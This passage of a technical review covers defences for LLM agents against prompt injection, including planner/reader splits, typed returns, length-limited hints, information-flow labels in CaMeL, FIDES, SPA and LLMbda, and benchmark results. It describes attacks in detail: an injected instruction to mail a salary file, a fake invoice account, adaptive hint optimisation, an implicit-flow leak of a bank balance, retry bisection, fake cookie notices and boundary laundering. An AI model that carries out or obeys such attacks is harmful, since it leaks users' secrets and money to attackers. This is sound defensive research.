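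There is good evidence for adding a reader when the plan is fixed. Rahman and Kim, whose disguised attacks had got past SecAlign, ran the same attacks on a small Llama model split into two roles. The planner issued the tool call without seeing the web page, and the reader summarised the page without having the secret token. None of the 210 attacks stole the token. Of these, 100 used openly worded injections, 80 disguised the leak as routine data handling, and 30 asked for the token in an encoded form. A single agent using the same Llama model leaked the token in 21.2% of the disguised attacks.

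The split agent also completed nine of ten clean tasks, judged by whether its summary named the page's main subjects. Rahman and Kim call this "the friendly case", because the agent took one step and its plan did not depend on the page. The reader also never needed the token, which had no legitimate use in the task. They say the zeros follow largely from the design, since a reader cannot leak a secret it does not have. They also mention one slip by the planner in 100 trials, which is hard to reconcile with their count of zero.

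Splitting the agent works much less well for bug fixing. In the bug-fixing test by Hu and colleagues, the untrusted text was the bug report, and an undefended agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs. When they split the agent and let nothing pass from the reader to the planner, it fixed none, because the planner did not know what was wrong. Dongol's proofs do not cover agents that choose each action as they go, since such agents have no plan fixed in advance to compare them with.

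### Passing back numbers and choices

Extending Willison's exception for verifiable answers can help the planner. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. The quarantined model first answers yes or no, and the planner sees only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool.

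An outsider could use a yes-or-no answer to put a bogus meeting in Alice's calendar, but the answer is too short to carry an instruction to send the salary file. The quarantined model could handle a to-do list similarly, by picking from a fixed list of actions such as "schedule a meeting" or "forward an email". Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo runs.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) developed and tested the idea in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined model may return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. It may also return lists of these values, but only short ones, because a long series of numbers could spell out a message. Free text still goes into variables that the planner cannot read.

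They built three agents for tasks in which the planner needs to know something about the untrusted text:

- A shopping agent looks for products in a simulated online store, where a malicious review claims that the item is an illegal substance and orders the agent to leave the page. The quarantined model turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
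- A scheduling agent arranges meetings by email with a recipient who may demand the user's full calendar. The quarantined model converts the conversation into a list of time slots and puts the description of the meeting into a variable.
- A bug-fixing agent works on 180 real reports from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of software bugs, with a request to create an unrelated file added to each report. The quarantined model passes on the type of bug, the likely difficulty, and the numbers of the suspect files and lines. A second agent, which has not read the report, writes three repair plans. A judge that has read it returns only the number of the best plan.

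| Agent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, restricted types | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, restricted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and scheduling agents lost no successes, because a planner can choose a product from review scores or a meeting time from a list of slots. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, because bug reports contain explanations that do not fit into categories and line numbers. The zeros in the last column are limited evidence of protection, since the tests used one fixed injection for each agent. The design is stronger evidence, because a score between 0 and 10 cannot contain an instruction, however the review is worded.

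A review can still contain false information. Jacob and colleagues say that their method does not stop misinformation, such as a report that leads the quarantined model to name irrelevant files. Taking the median score limits the effect of one dishonest review, but it would not help much if most of the reviews were fake.

The developer also has to work out which facts each task needs, and the bug-fixing format took considerable testing on a separate set of bugs. That effort is reasonable for an agent that does one job many times. But Alice's assistant receives requests that nobody has designed a format for, and it would skip any to-do item that matches none of the listed actions.

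### Passing back a short hint

Twin Agent, from an overlapping group of researchers at Berkeley, lets free text through but limits its length. Its Explore Agent reads the untrusted text but cannot take consequential actions, while its Safe Agent has the tools and never sees that text. At each step the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 characters, or 200 in the AgentDojo tests. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so the hint only has to supply what is missing for the next action. For Alice's to-do list, a hint might be "Book a room for Thursday's budget meeting".

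Hu and colleagues rely on the observation that injections can still trick recent models, but usually only if they are long and build up a persuasive story. A separate model also checks each hint for signs of an injection and blocks suspicious ones, and the Safe Agent's prompt includes a warning not to treat hints as commands.

Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, slightly more than the undefended agent, and reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 97.0% to zero. On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 62.9% of the tasks, against 61.9% for the undefended agent, and reduced the attack success rate from 41.5% to 0.1%. CaMeL completed 30.9%, though with fewer retries than its default setting allows. Twin Agent completed 66.7% of the Slack tasks, against 90.5% for the undefended agent, but gains on banking and travel offset this drop in the average. On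 a third benchmark, with 60 tasks involving finance and customer records, Twin Agent reduced the attack success rate from 10.0% to 3.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 26.7% to 3.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so two of the 60 attacks still worked on each model.

Hu and colleagues also attacked the bug-fixing version using their knowledge of how it worked. They had a language model write and refine short hints that might persuade the Safe Agent to delete a file or write a secret code to a new one. They then planted the best hints in bug reports, with a request to copy them out. Malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 runs, and in 11 of these (4.7% of all runs) the Safe Agent carried out the attack. The researchers repeated each of the 11 attacks five times and none worked again, so they attributed the successes to chance, though an attacker who can file many bug reports would get many chances.

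The adaptive attack was also limited because Hu and colleagues refined the hints against a single response from the Safe Agent. Optimising them over whole tasks would have taken too many resources. In attacks on other defences, Nasr and colleagues usually got past the injection filters they tested, which suggests that a larger search might do better.

The bug-fixing test may overstate how well the design would protect an office assistant. Deleting a file for no reason looks odd during a bug fix, so the agent has some basis for refusing. But "Send the salary file to the new payroll contractor" is well under 100 characters and looks much like something Alice might have put on her to-do list, so neither a length limit nor a detector can establish whether she wrote it.

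Developers can adjust the protection by changing the limit. In a small test with limits from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more likely to succeed. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much per bug as the ordinary agent. Unlike a yes-or-no answer or a score, a short hint comes with no guarantee, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might defeat it.

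## Labels that follow data to its destination

Ordinary software can determine whether Alice or an outsider wrote an instruction if it records where each piece of text came from and keeps that record attached as the text moves through the assistant. Several designs combine such labels with the split between a planning model and a reading model.

The split needs labels as well because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account. The user asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent fetches it and makes the payment. Every step matches the request, but the money goes to the attacker. The attack works even though the planner never reads the invoice, because the invoice needs no hidden instruction.

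According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a sandbox controls only whether an agent can reach data, not where the data goes afterwards. Alice's assistant needs the salary file to prepare a budget and the mail tool to answer Bob, so a sandbox that allows both cannot stop it from mailing the salaries to Bob. Information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s, tracks data from where it enters a system to where it leaves.

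### Confidentiality and integrity labels

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records how much the system can trust it. In the simplest version, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. For example, Alice's typed request is trusted and the outsider's email is untrusted.

Software has to compare labels, so they need an order. Costa and colleagues write ⊑ for "no more restricted than", so public ⊑ secret and trusted ⊑ untrusted. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restricted label that is at least as restricted as both. Data derived from two inputs gets the join of their labels, so a summary of a public page and a secret file is secret. Labels with such an order and a join for every pair form a lattice.

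Two levels are too coarse for an office where different people may read different files. A finer confidentiality label lists the permitted readers. Suppose A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another. Text derived from both files may go only to people on both lists:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A summary of both files sent to A or D could reveal something from the file that person may not read. A finer integrity label lists everyone who could have written to the data. The join of two such labels is the union of their lists, because any of the four people could have influenced a text derived from both files.

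These labels would have stopped the budget reply in which Alice's assistant named people's salaries to Bob. Bob is not on the salary file's list of readers, so he is not on the list of readers for anything the assistant writes with that file in its context.

### Two rules from the 1970s

The Bell-LaPadula model, from 1973, protects confidentiality by keeping sensitive data away from anyone without the authority to receive it. Kenneth Biba's model, from 1977, protects integrity by keeping untrusted data from influencing anything that requires trusted input. Girrens and Wang combine the two into one rule. Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

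*C*(*s*) ⊑ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*d*) ⊑ *I*(*s*),

where *C* is the confidentiality level and *I* is the level of trust. In this formula, a higher *I* means more trust, the reverse of the order that Costa and colleagues use.

Narisetty and colleagues explain how Biba's rules apply to an agent. When a model reads untrusted text, its integrity level drops to that of the text, and it may no longer authorise actions that require a higher level. This drop records that the outsider's email has influenced the model, but it has no effect unless the system also enforces the ban on authorising those actions.

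If the outsider's email tells Alice's assistant to send the salaries to an outside address, both models forbid it. Biba's model forbids it because an untrusted email prompted the action, and the other model because the outsider is not a permitted reader. Only Biba's model helps with the fake invoice, because paying it reveals nothing secret to the attacker.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) keeps the privileged and quarantined models of the dual-model pattern and attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a plan to message Bob about a meeting, where the agent has to find his address in a team channel.

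1. The privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, asks the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and tags them with their sources and permitted readers.
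3. The quarantined model extracts an address, and the interpreter stores it in a variable that inherits the tags of the messages.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter passes the tool call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a short Python function that either allows or denies the call. A policy that requires a trusted recipient denies this one, because anyone able to post in the channel could have supplied the address.

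The policy denies the call even if the address really is Bob's, because a tag records only where a value came from. Tags can also differ within a single item. The permitted readers of a calendar event are the user and the people invited, and its description is trusted only if the user wrote it.

The program fixes which tool calls are possible. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a call that the program lacks (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*).

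Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, against 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Later runs with other models found losses larger than seven percentage points. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on all 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the other 48, the plan did not do what the user had asked, and policies stopped most of the rest. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but caused the largest drop in completed ordinary tasks on four of the five.

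Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists. When every agent ran CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers set no data policies, so the loss came from having to write the plan in advance. The planner must write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, and the researchers had to add descriptions of the output formats to get reasonable results. Stronger models seem to lose less, but calls blocked by data policies would add to the loss.

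The benefit also depends on the model. In a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted to teams of agents, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against undefended GPT-4.1 and never against undefended GPT-5.5. They warn that the GPT-5.5 result may be due to weak attacks, and that stronger ones have succeeded against every frontier model tested. CaMeL cut the average success rate across the study's five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded all used text that lost its label when one agent instructed another.

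### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, does not need a complete program in advance. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time, like an ordinary agent, and the planner's context has a label. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the context's and hides the data in a variable only if showing it to the planner would make the context more restricted. FIDES can do this field by field, so the planner may see an email's date while the body stays hidden.

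As in the dual-model pattern, the planner can pass variables to tools without reading them, or it can have a quarantined model answer questions about them. Each answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels of everything the quarantined model received. The label can also record the form of the answer, such as yes-or-no or free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no for an action that would otherwise require trusted data. If the planner needs the full text, it can inspect the variable, but this adds the text's restrictions to the planner's context.

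Two policies use these labels. Under the trusted-action policy, a consequential call can proceed only if the planner chose it in a trusted context and every argument that needs to be trusted is trusted. A messaging tool, for example, might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body. Under the permitted-flow policy, a call that sends data out can proceed only if all its recipients may read the data. If *R* is the set of recipients and *S* is the set of permitted readers, the condition is *R* ⊆ *S*.

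*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a tool call that sends data if the call satisfies either policy. Alice can then send the salary file to an outside auditor if she asks for this herself in a trusted context. An injected email could still make the assistant send the file to someone in personnel who is already allowed to read it, which would be a nuisance but would not leak the data.

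Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic planner that puts every tool result straight into its context. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that each completed with GPT-4o and no attack present.

| Environment | Basic planner, no policies | Basic planner, policies enforced | FIDES, policies enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
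| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner on average, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. It did worse on travel tasks. The policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context, so they did not hurt the basic planner's results there, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables in FIDES. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

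Many of the remaining failures were intended, because the policies blocked the banking tasks whose instructions came from a file. One success was partly luck. The agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, judged a large payment suspicious, and changed the password without opening the descriptions.

In the attack tests without policies, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because the FIDES planner could open an untrusted variable and act on what it read. With the policies enforced, no genuine attack succeeded against either planner. The protection therefore came from the policies, and the variables let the planner complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked.

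These zeros depend on correct labels, and the benchmark made labelling unusually easy. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, but people in a real office don't know in advance which fields attackers will target. They listed only an email's sender and recipients as its readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. A company could copy a file's readers from its access-control list, but it would also copy any mistakes in that list.

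Another weakness, according to Narisetty and colleagues, is that these systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, including text pasted from a stranger's web page. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Their objection to fixed attack sets also applies to CaMeL and FIDES, although they think a fixed rule is probably harder to defeat than a classifier.

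### Label creep

A model's answer can depend on anything in its context, and nobody can reliably work out which parts it used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open research problem. The cautious solution is to give the answer the join of all the labels in the context, but labels then become more restrictive as the agent works. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) calls this label creep, the common name. In *APPA* (2026), the label on an agent's run can never loosen as the agent takes in more data.

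Reading one document can be enough to block an agent's later actions. In an example from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent fetches a page from phony.com, and its current label then records that phony.com has influenced it. When the agent next tries to write somewhere that only the user may influence, the system stops it with an error. Similarly, Alice's assistant could read a newsletter in the morning and be unable to book a room for her afterwards. Confidentiality restrictions also accumulate. If the assistant reads the salary file and then a note that only Alice and Bob may see, it can share the resulting text only with Alice.

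Label creep largely explains why the basic planner's score on banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5% once Costa and colleagues enforced the policies. Hiding data in variables slows the creep because the planner's context keeps a less restrictive label for longer. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that estimates which messages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so the new answer can carry a less restrictive label. They left this method out of FIDES for simplicity.

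### Approval, endorsement and declassification

When a policy blocks something Alice wants, she needs a way to make an exception. She could approve that one tool call, which leaves the labels unchanged. She could endorse the data, which raises its integrity label from untrusted to trusted. Or she could declassify it, which loosens its confidentiality label so that more people may read it.

Kolluri and colleagues compare approval and endorsement using a harmless email with ten to-do items, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the assistant opens the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and Alice has to approve all ten calls. If she endorses the email first, the assistant can make all ten calls after asking her once. But her endorsement covers everything in the email, so if an outsider had added an eleventh item, she would have to notice it.

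The PRUDENTIA agent offers endorsement but not declassification, on the grounds that whether it is right to release private data depends heavily on the situation, so the user should decide on each call. The salary total might be fine to send to Bob for a budget discussion, for example, but not to a supplier. *Agent libOS* (2026) allows declassification, but each release works only once and only for a particular recipient and content. Permission to send Bob the total could not be reused to send him the whole file.

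All of these exceptions depend on someone paying attention. Kolluri and colleagues cite GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor as typical. It runs read-only tools without asking but requests approval before using others. Frequent requests encourage people to click "OK" without reading, a habit known as confirmation fatigue.

### Counting the approvals

PRUDENTIA is designed to ask the user fewer questions. It extends FIDES by showing the planner the labels and each tool's policy, so the planner can look for a plan that breaks no policy. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and which calls it expects to make next. It can then either ask the user to endorse the contents or open the variable without asking, which makes sense if no consequential call will follow.

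Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures. For a run *τ* of a task, let *v*(*τ*) be the number of tool calls that break a policy, each of which a person would have to approve. For *n* tasks with runs *τ*₁ to *τ*ₙ, the human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is

HITL load = Σ *v*(*τ*ᵢ), summed over the tasks that the agent completes,

and the task completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task is

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*(*τ*ᵢ) ≤ *k*) / *n*.

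TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no help, and TCR@∞ allows unlimited approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons, including those for CaMeL and FIDES, were unfair to these defences. Those comparisons measured the defended agent by TCR@0 and the undefended agent by TCR@∞, so the defended agent had to work without any approvals, while nobody counted the approvals that an undefended agent would need to be safe. For a fairer comparison, Kolluri and colleagues made the basic agent ask for approval before every consequential call and let the other agents ask only when a call broke a policy. The results for AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini were as follows.

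| Agent | HITL load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%. Another benchmark, WASP, asks agents to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated websites. There PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and blocked every attack, while between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted the basic agent, depending on the model and website. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every setting. The tasks suited it well, since the agent never had to read a post to decide what to do.

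The argument about fairness holds if the realistic alternative is an agent that stops to ask. A company that already lets its assistant act without approval would see only the lost tasks, although it is also accepting the risk of an attack. The HITL load counts only completed tasks, so an agent that fails on the hard ones can appear to need less help. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that people would approve the right calls. They acknowledge that labels can replace approvals only as a defence against attackers, since a model can also misread a request on its own.

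### Stored data and advance checks

Labels also have to last as long as the data does. In the example from Girrens and Wang, the user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The attacker's account number could sit in storage overnight and cause the theft the next day.

The SPA system stores each result with its label. When the planner handles a later request, it sees only a description of the result, such as its format and purpose. The value itself returns during execution with its original label, so an untrusted account number stays untrusted in later requests. SPA also makes the planner write a complete plan before any tool runs, checks the labels throughout the plan, and rejects it if any step breaks a rule.

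Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano. None of 949 attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version that spreads each task over several requests. Fixing the plan in advance had already cut the number of successful AgentDojo attacks to four (0.4%), and the label checks prevented those four. But the checks also stopped about 53% of runs and cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The test gives little evidence about the invoice problem, since Girrens and Wang concede that it only weakly covers delayed attacks through stored data.

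SPA loses so many tasks partly because it requires the same level of trust for all of a tool's inputs and rejects the plan if even one argument is untrusted. Girrens and Wang suggest setting a separate requirement for each argument, which FIDES already allows, and endorsing untrusted data (treating it as trusted) after an explicit check.

CaMeL's interpreter detects a violation only when it reaches the offending call. By then, the agent may have used tokens or taken other actions. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check CaMeL's program before it runs. CaMeLoT turns the program into a map of its possible steps and marks which values are untrusted. A standard verification tool then searches every path for a violation. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the path and rewrites the program. For the message to Bob, CaMeLoT would reject the program before the agent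 had read the channel.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring a security team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to express 28 of CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo in CaMeLoT and reproduced 22. The other six depend on facts available only while the program is running, such as who can read a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL's interpreter still has to check them.

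## Leaks that labels miss

A label protects a secret only if the software attaches it to everything the secret affects. Copies are easy to label, since a summary of the salary file gets the file's label. But a secret can also affect which steps a program takes, and someone who sees those steps may work out the secret without receiving a copy. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow.

### A variable left unchanged

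Garby, Gordon and Sands found such a leak in CaMeL's interpreter (*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, 2026). In their example, an agent manages a customer's bank account, and an attacker wants to know whether the balance is above some threshold. The interpreter blocks a program that emails the attacker when the balance is high, because it detects that the decision to send depends on a secret. An indirect program succeeds by using two extra variables, *tmp* and *rich*, which both start out true and public.

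| Step in the program | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above the threshold, set *tmp* to false | *tmp* becomes false and secret | Nothing happens, so *tmp* stays true and public |
| If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false | Nothing happens, so *rich* stays true and public | *rich* becomes false and stays public |
| If *rich* is true, email the attacker | The email goes out | No email |

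The attacker learns whether the balance is high from whether an email arrives. CaMeL's interpreter raises a variable's label when a step that depends on a secret changes the variable. When the balance is high, the program skips the step that would have changed *rich*, so *rich* keeps its public label even though its value reveals the secret. J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

The standard remedy is to stop a program when it tries to change a public variable under a secret condition. This would stop the high-balance run at the first step.

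An outsider would struggle to exploit this hole directly, because CaMeL's planner writes the program before any outside text arrives. The attacker's instructions would have to reach the planner another way, for example in text the user pasted into the request. Garby and colleagues found a second flaw that looks easier to trigger by accident. If a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, as programs commonly do when filling in templates, CaMeL treats the value as trusted.

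### Retries, errors and timing

Stopping the program also leaks information. If it stops only when the balance is high, anyone who knows it stopped knows the balance is high. Most information-flow systems accept this leak because it reveals only about one bit per run, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

Retrying can make the leak much larger. When a CaMeL program fails, ordinary code outside the interpreter requests another from the planner, and the labels start afresh. Whether a program fails can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question about the secret, and the next program can test a new question based on that answer. If each answer halves the possible range, 20 are enough to identify any whole-number balance from 0 to 1,048,575. CaMeL's developers knew that error messages could carry information between attempts, and they censor the messages, but Garby and colleagues point out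 that the censoring has no formal guarantee.

Even without a retry loop, errors can leak information if a program crashes depending on a secret value and an outsider can see the crash. Running time can also reveal a secret, for example when a program repeats a step for each item on a confidential list. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated leaks through errors and indirect dependencies in their own system. They also discussed a timing leak, which their implementation reduces.

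Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES provides explicit secrecy, which covers data that passes directly from one place to another. They deliberately leave implicit flows out of this guarantee, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the secrets behind those choices. Timing and the size of network messages also fall outside their model. They argue that full protection would be too restrictive, because it would amount to banning any publicly visible write after the agent had read something secret. Under such a ban, Alice's assistant could no longer post to a page that Bob can read once it had opened the salary file.

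### LLMbda and its theorem

Garby and colleagues address this problem with LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. CaMeL and FIDES build the split between a planning model and a reading model into their architecture, whereas a programmer can write it in a few lines of LLMbda. A program can make a temporary copy of its conversation with a model, clear the copy, have the model read the outsider's email there, and keep only the answer.

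As in FIDES, both the data and the conversation have labels, so everything the model produces after reading the outsider's email is untrusted, including the results of any code it writes in that conversation.

The main theorem is a form of noninterference. Suppose two runs start with inputs that differ only in data an observer is not allowed to see, such as two different salary files. Noninterference means that the observer has the same chance of seeing any particular result in both runs, so the results reveal nothing about which file the agent used. The theorem does not cover what the observer could learn from whether the program finishes, and a run that a label check stops counts as unfinished.

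Garby and colleagues also put a limit on what that exception can reveal. Let μ and ν give the probabilities of the results that the observer could see in the two cases. Let Δ(μ, ν) be the distance between them, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no results in common, and let div be the probability that a run does not finish. Then

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

If runs fail to finish 10% of the time in both cases, the distance is at most 0.1. If every run finishes, it is zero.

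The theorem holds for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and FIDES's guarantee applies to one particular agent loop. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data cannot expose secrets to people who aren't allowed to read them, whatever the data contains.

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified all of this. The proofs also cover the interpreter that runs the agents and calls the model, which rules out mismatches between the design and the running program, the source of each of the CaMeL flaws above.

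The guarantee holds only if the developer labels data correctly where it enters and puts a check on every sensitive tool. A plan that endorses too freely can still let an attacker's data through those checks. The theorem compares final results, so it does not cover leaks through how long a run takes. It also assumes that all the data sources are inside the program, whereas a real assistant talks to mail servers and websites. Finally, it allows a leak through whether a run finishes, so an attacker who could trigger many runs and see which ones failed might collect a secret bit by bit.

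### Randori

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda. The model writes a program for the user's task and tests it on artificial data, revising it until it works. The program then runs once on the real data. Failures on the artificial data reveal nothing secret, so the model can retry safely.

They tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Sixteen tasks, nine attacks and three repetitions gave 432 attacked runs per model, or 1,296 in total. All but two of the attacks failed. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, for the two models they also ran with CaMeL.

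| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, label checks on | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Turning on CaMeL's policies roughly halved its utility, while Randori did about as well as CaMeL with its policies off. But the comparison used only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are about 20 percentage points either way. It also favours Randori, which enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets the planner endorse data in advance. When Garby and colleagues stopped the planner from endorsing data in advance, Randori's utility fell from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5 and from 75.0% to 62.5% with the third model, Qwen3.7-plus.

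The two successful attacks show the risk of endorsement. Both occurred in the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the planner had endorsed the file before seeing it. Without endorsement, the label check blocks the attack but would also block a legitimate bill.

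The security result is weaker evidence about labels than the total suggests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a step that the user's task would never call for, such as a transfer during a request to summarise transactions. Fixing the plan in advance is normally enough to stop those attacks. Even with its policies off, CaMeL let through only five attacks in the completed runs. Two of them got past the fixed plan itself, because the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely and the planner wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file.

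### Agents that instruct other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that labels can also get lost when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, and an attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent correctly treats the summary as untrusted, but includes it in a written request to a second agent that sends messages. The second agent's planner takes the whole request as its user's instructions, so the agent also emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

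They call this boundary laundering. Their fix splits each request into plain instructions, which must not depend on anything a tool returned, and labelled variables, which the receiving planner cannot read. The interpreter enforces the division. With this fix, none of the 949 attacks succeeded on any of the five models tested, whereas a few had succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately. The fix reduced the share of AssetOpsBench tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

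This design does not retry failed programs, which addresses one of Garby and colleagues' criticisms. Another of their criticisms applies, because the design uses CaMeL's interpreter and can miss the same implicit flows. If such a flow left an untrusted value with a trusted label, the value could still end up in the instructions.

### Steering between approved branches

Untrusted data can also determine which of the planner's approved steps run. If a plan says to ask one agent when a search finds something and another when it does not, whoever controls the search results can decide which agent is asked. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. It breaks noninterference, but Peters-Gill and colleagues' guarantee allows it because the agent never leaves its plan.

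The danger grows with the number of branches in a plan. Foerster and colleagues studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A planner that cannot see the screen has to prepare for everything that might appear there, and its plans averaged about 40 branches, against fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. Many plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices. An attacker can draw a fake notice inside an advertisement. The model reading the screen then finds it, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. Labels help little here because the same click command can close a window or approve a payment, depending on what is under the cursor.

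*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured the problem on a new benchmark. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with separate planning and reading models. In the paper's defence, COBRA, the planner sets limits on each branch before the agent sees the screen, such as which websites it may contact and what it may submit there. Software then checks outgoing web requests and tool calls against those limits. None of the 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the utility of the agent with separate models.

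The benchmark favours COBRA because the researchers built it to test COBRA's parts one by one and counted an attack as successful when it broke the limits then in force. COBRA needs an approved description of a site's operations to control what the agent does there. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts, so an attacker who can post on a permitted site has more options. COBRA cannot control actions that send no web request or tool call, such as changing a file through a desktop program.

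### Labels that are wrong from the start

These systems trust whatever the user types, so if Alice pastes an outsider's email into her request, the email can steer the planner even if every later check works. LLMbda's theorem does not rule this out, because it takes the starting labels as given and treats unlabelled data as trusted and public.

Pasting can also expose secrets. By default, FIDES (Costa and colleagues) labels the user's messages public and trusted. If Alice pastes rows from the salary file into the chat, those rows lose the file's list of permitted readers. The assistant could then include them in a reply to Bob without breaking the rule on who may receive data. FIDES allows other labels for user messages, but something has to choose them.

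Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail when deciding which email header, passage or upstream agent to trust, a decision that none of the systems they reviewed fully specifies. Software could mark all pasted text as untrusted, but people often paste in instructions they want the assistant to follow.

### Paraphrase and memory

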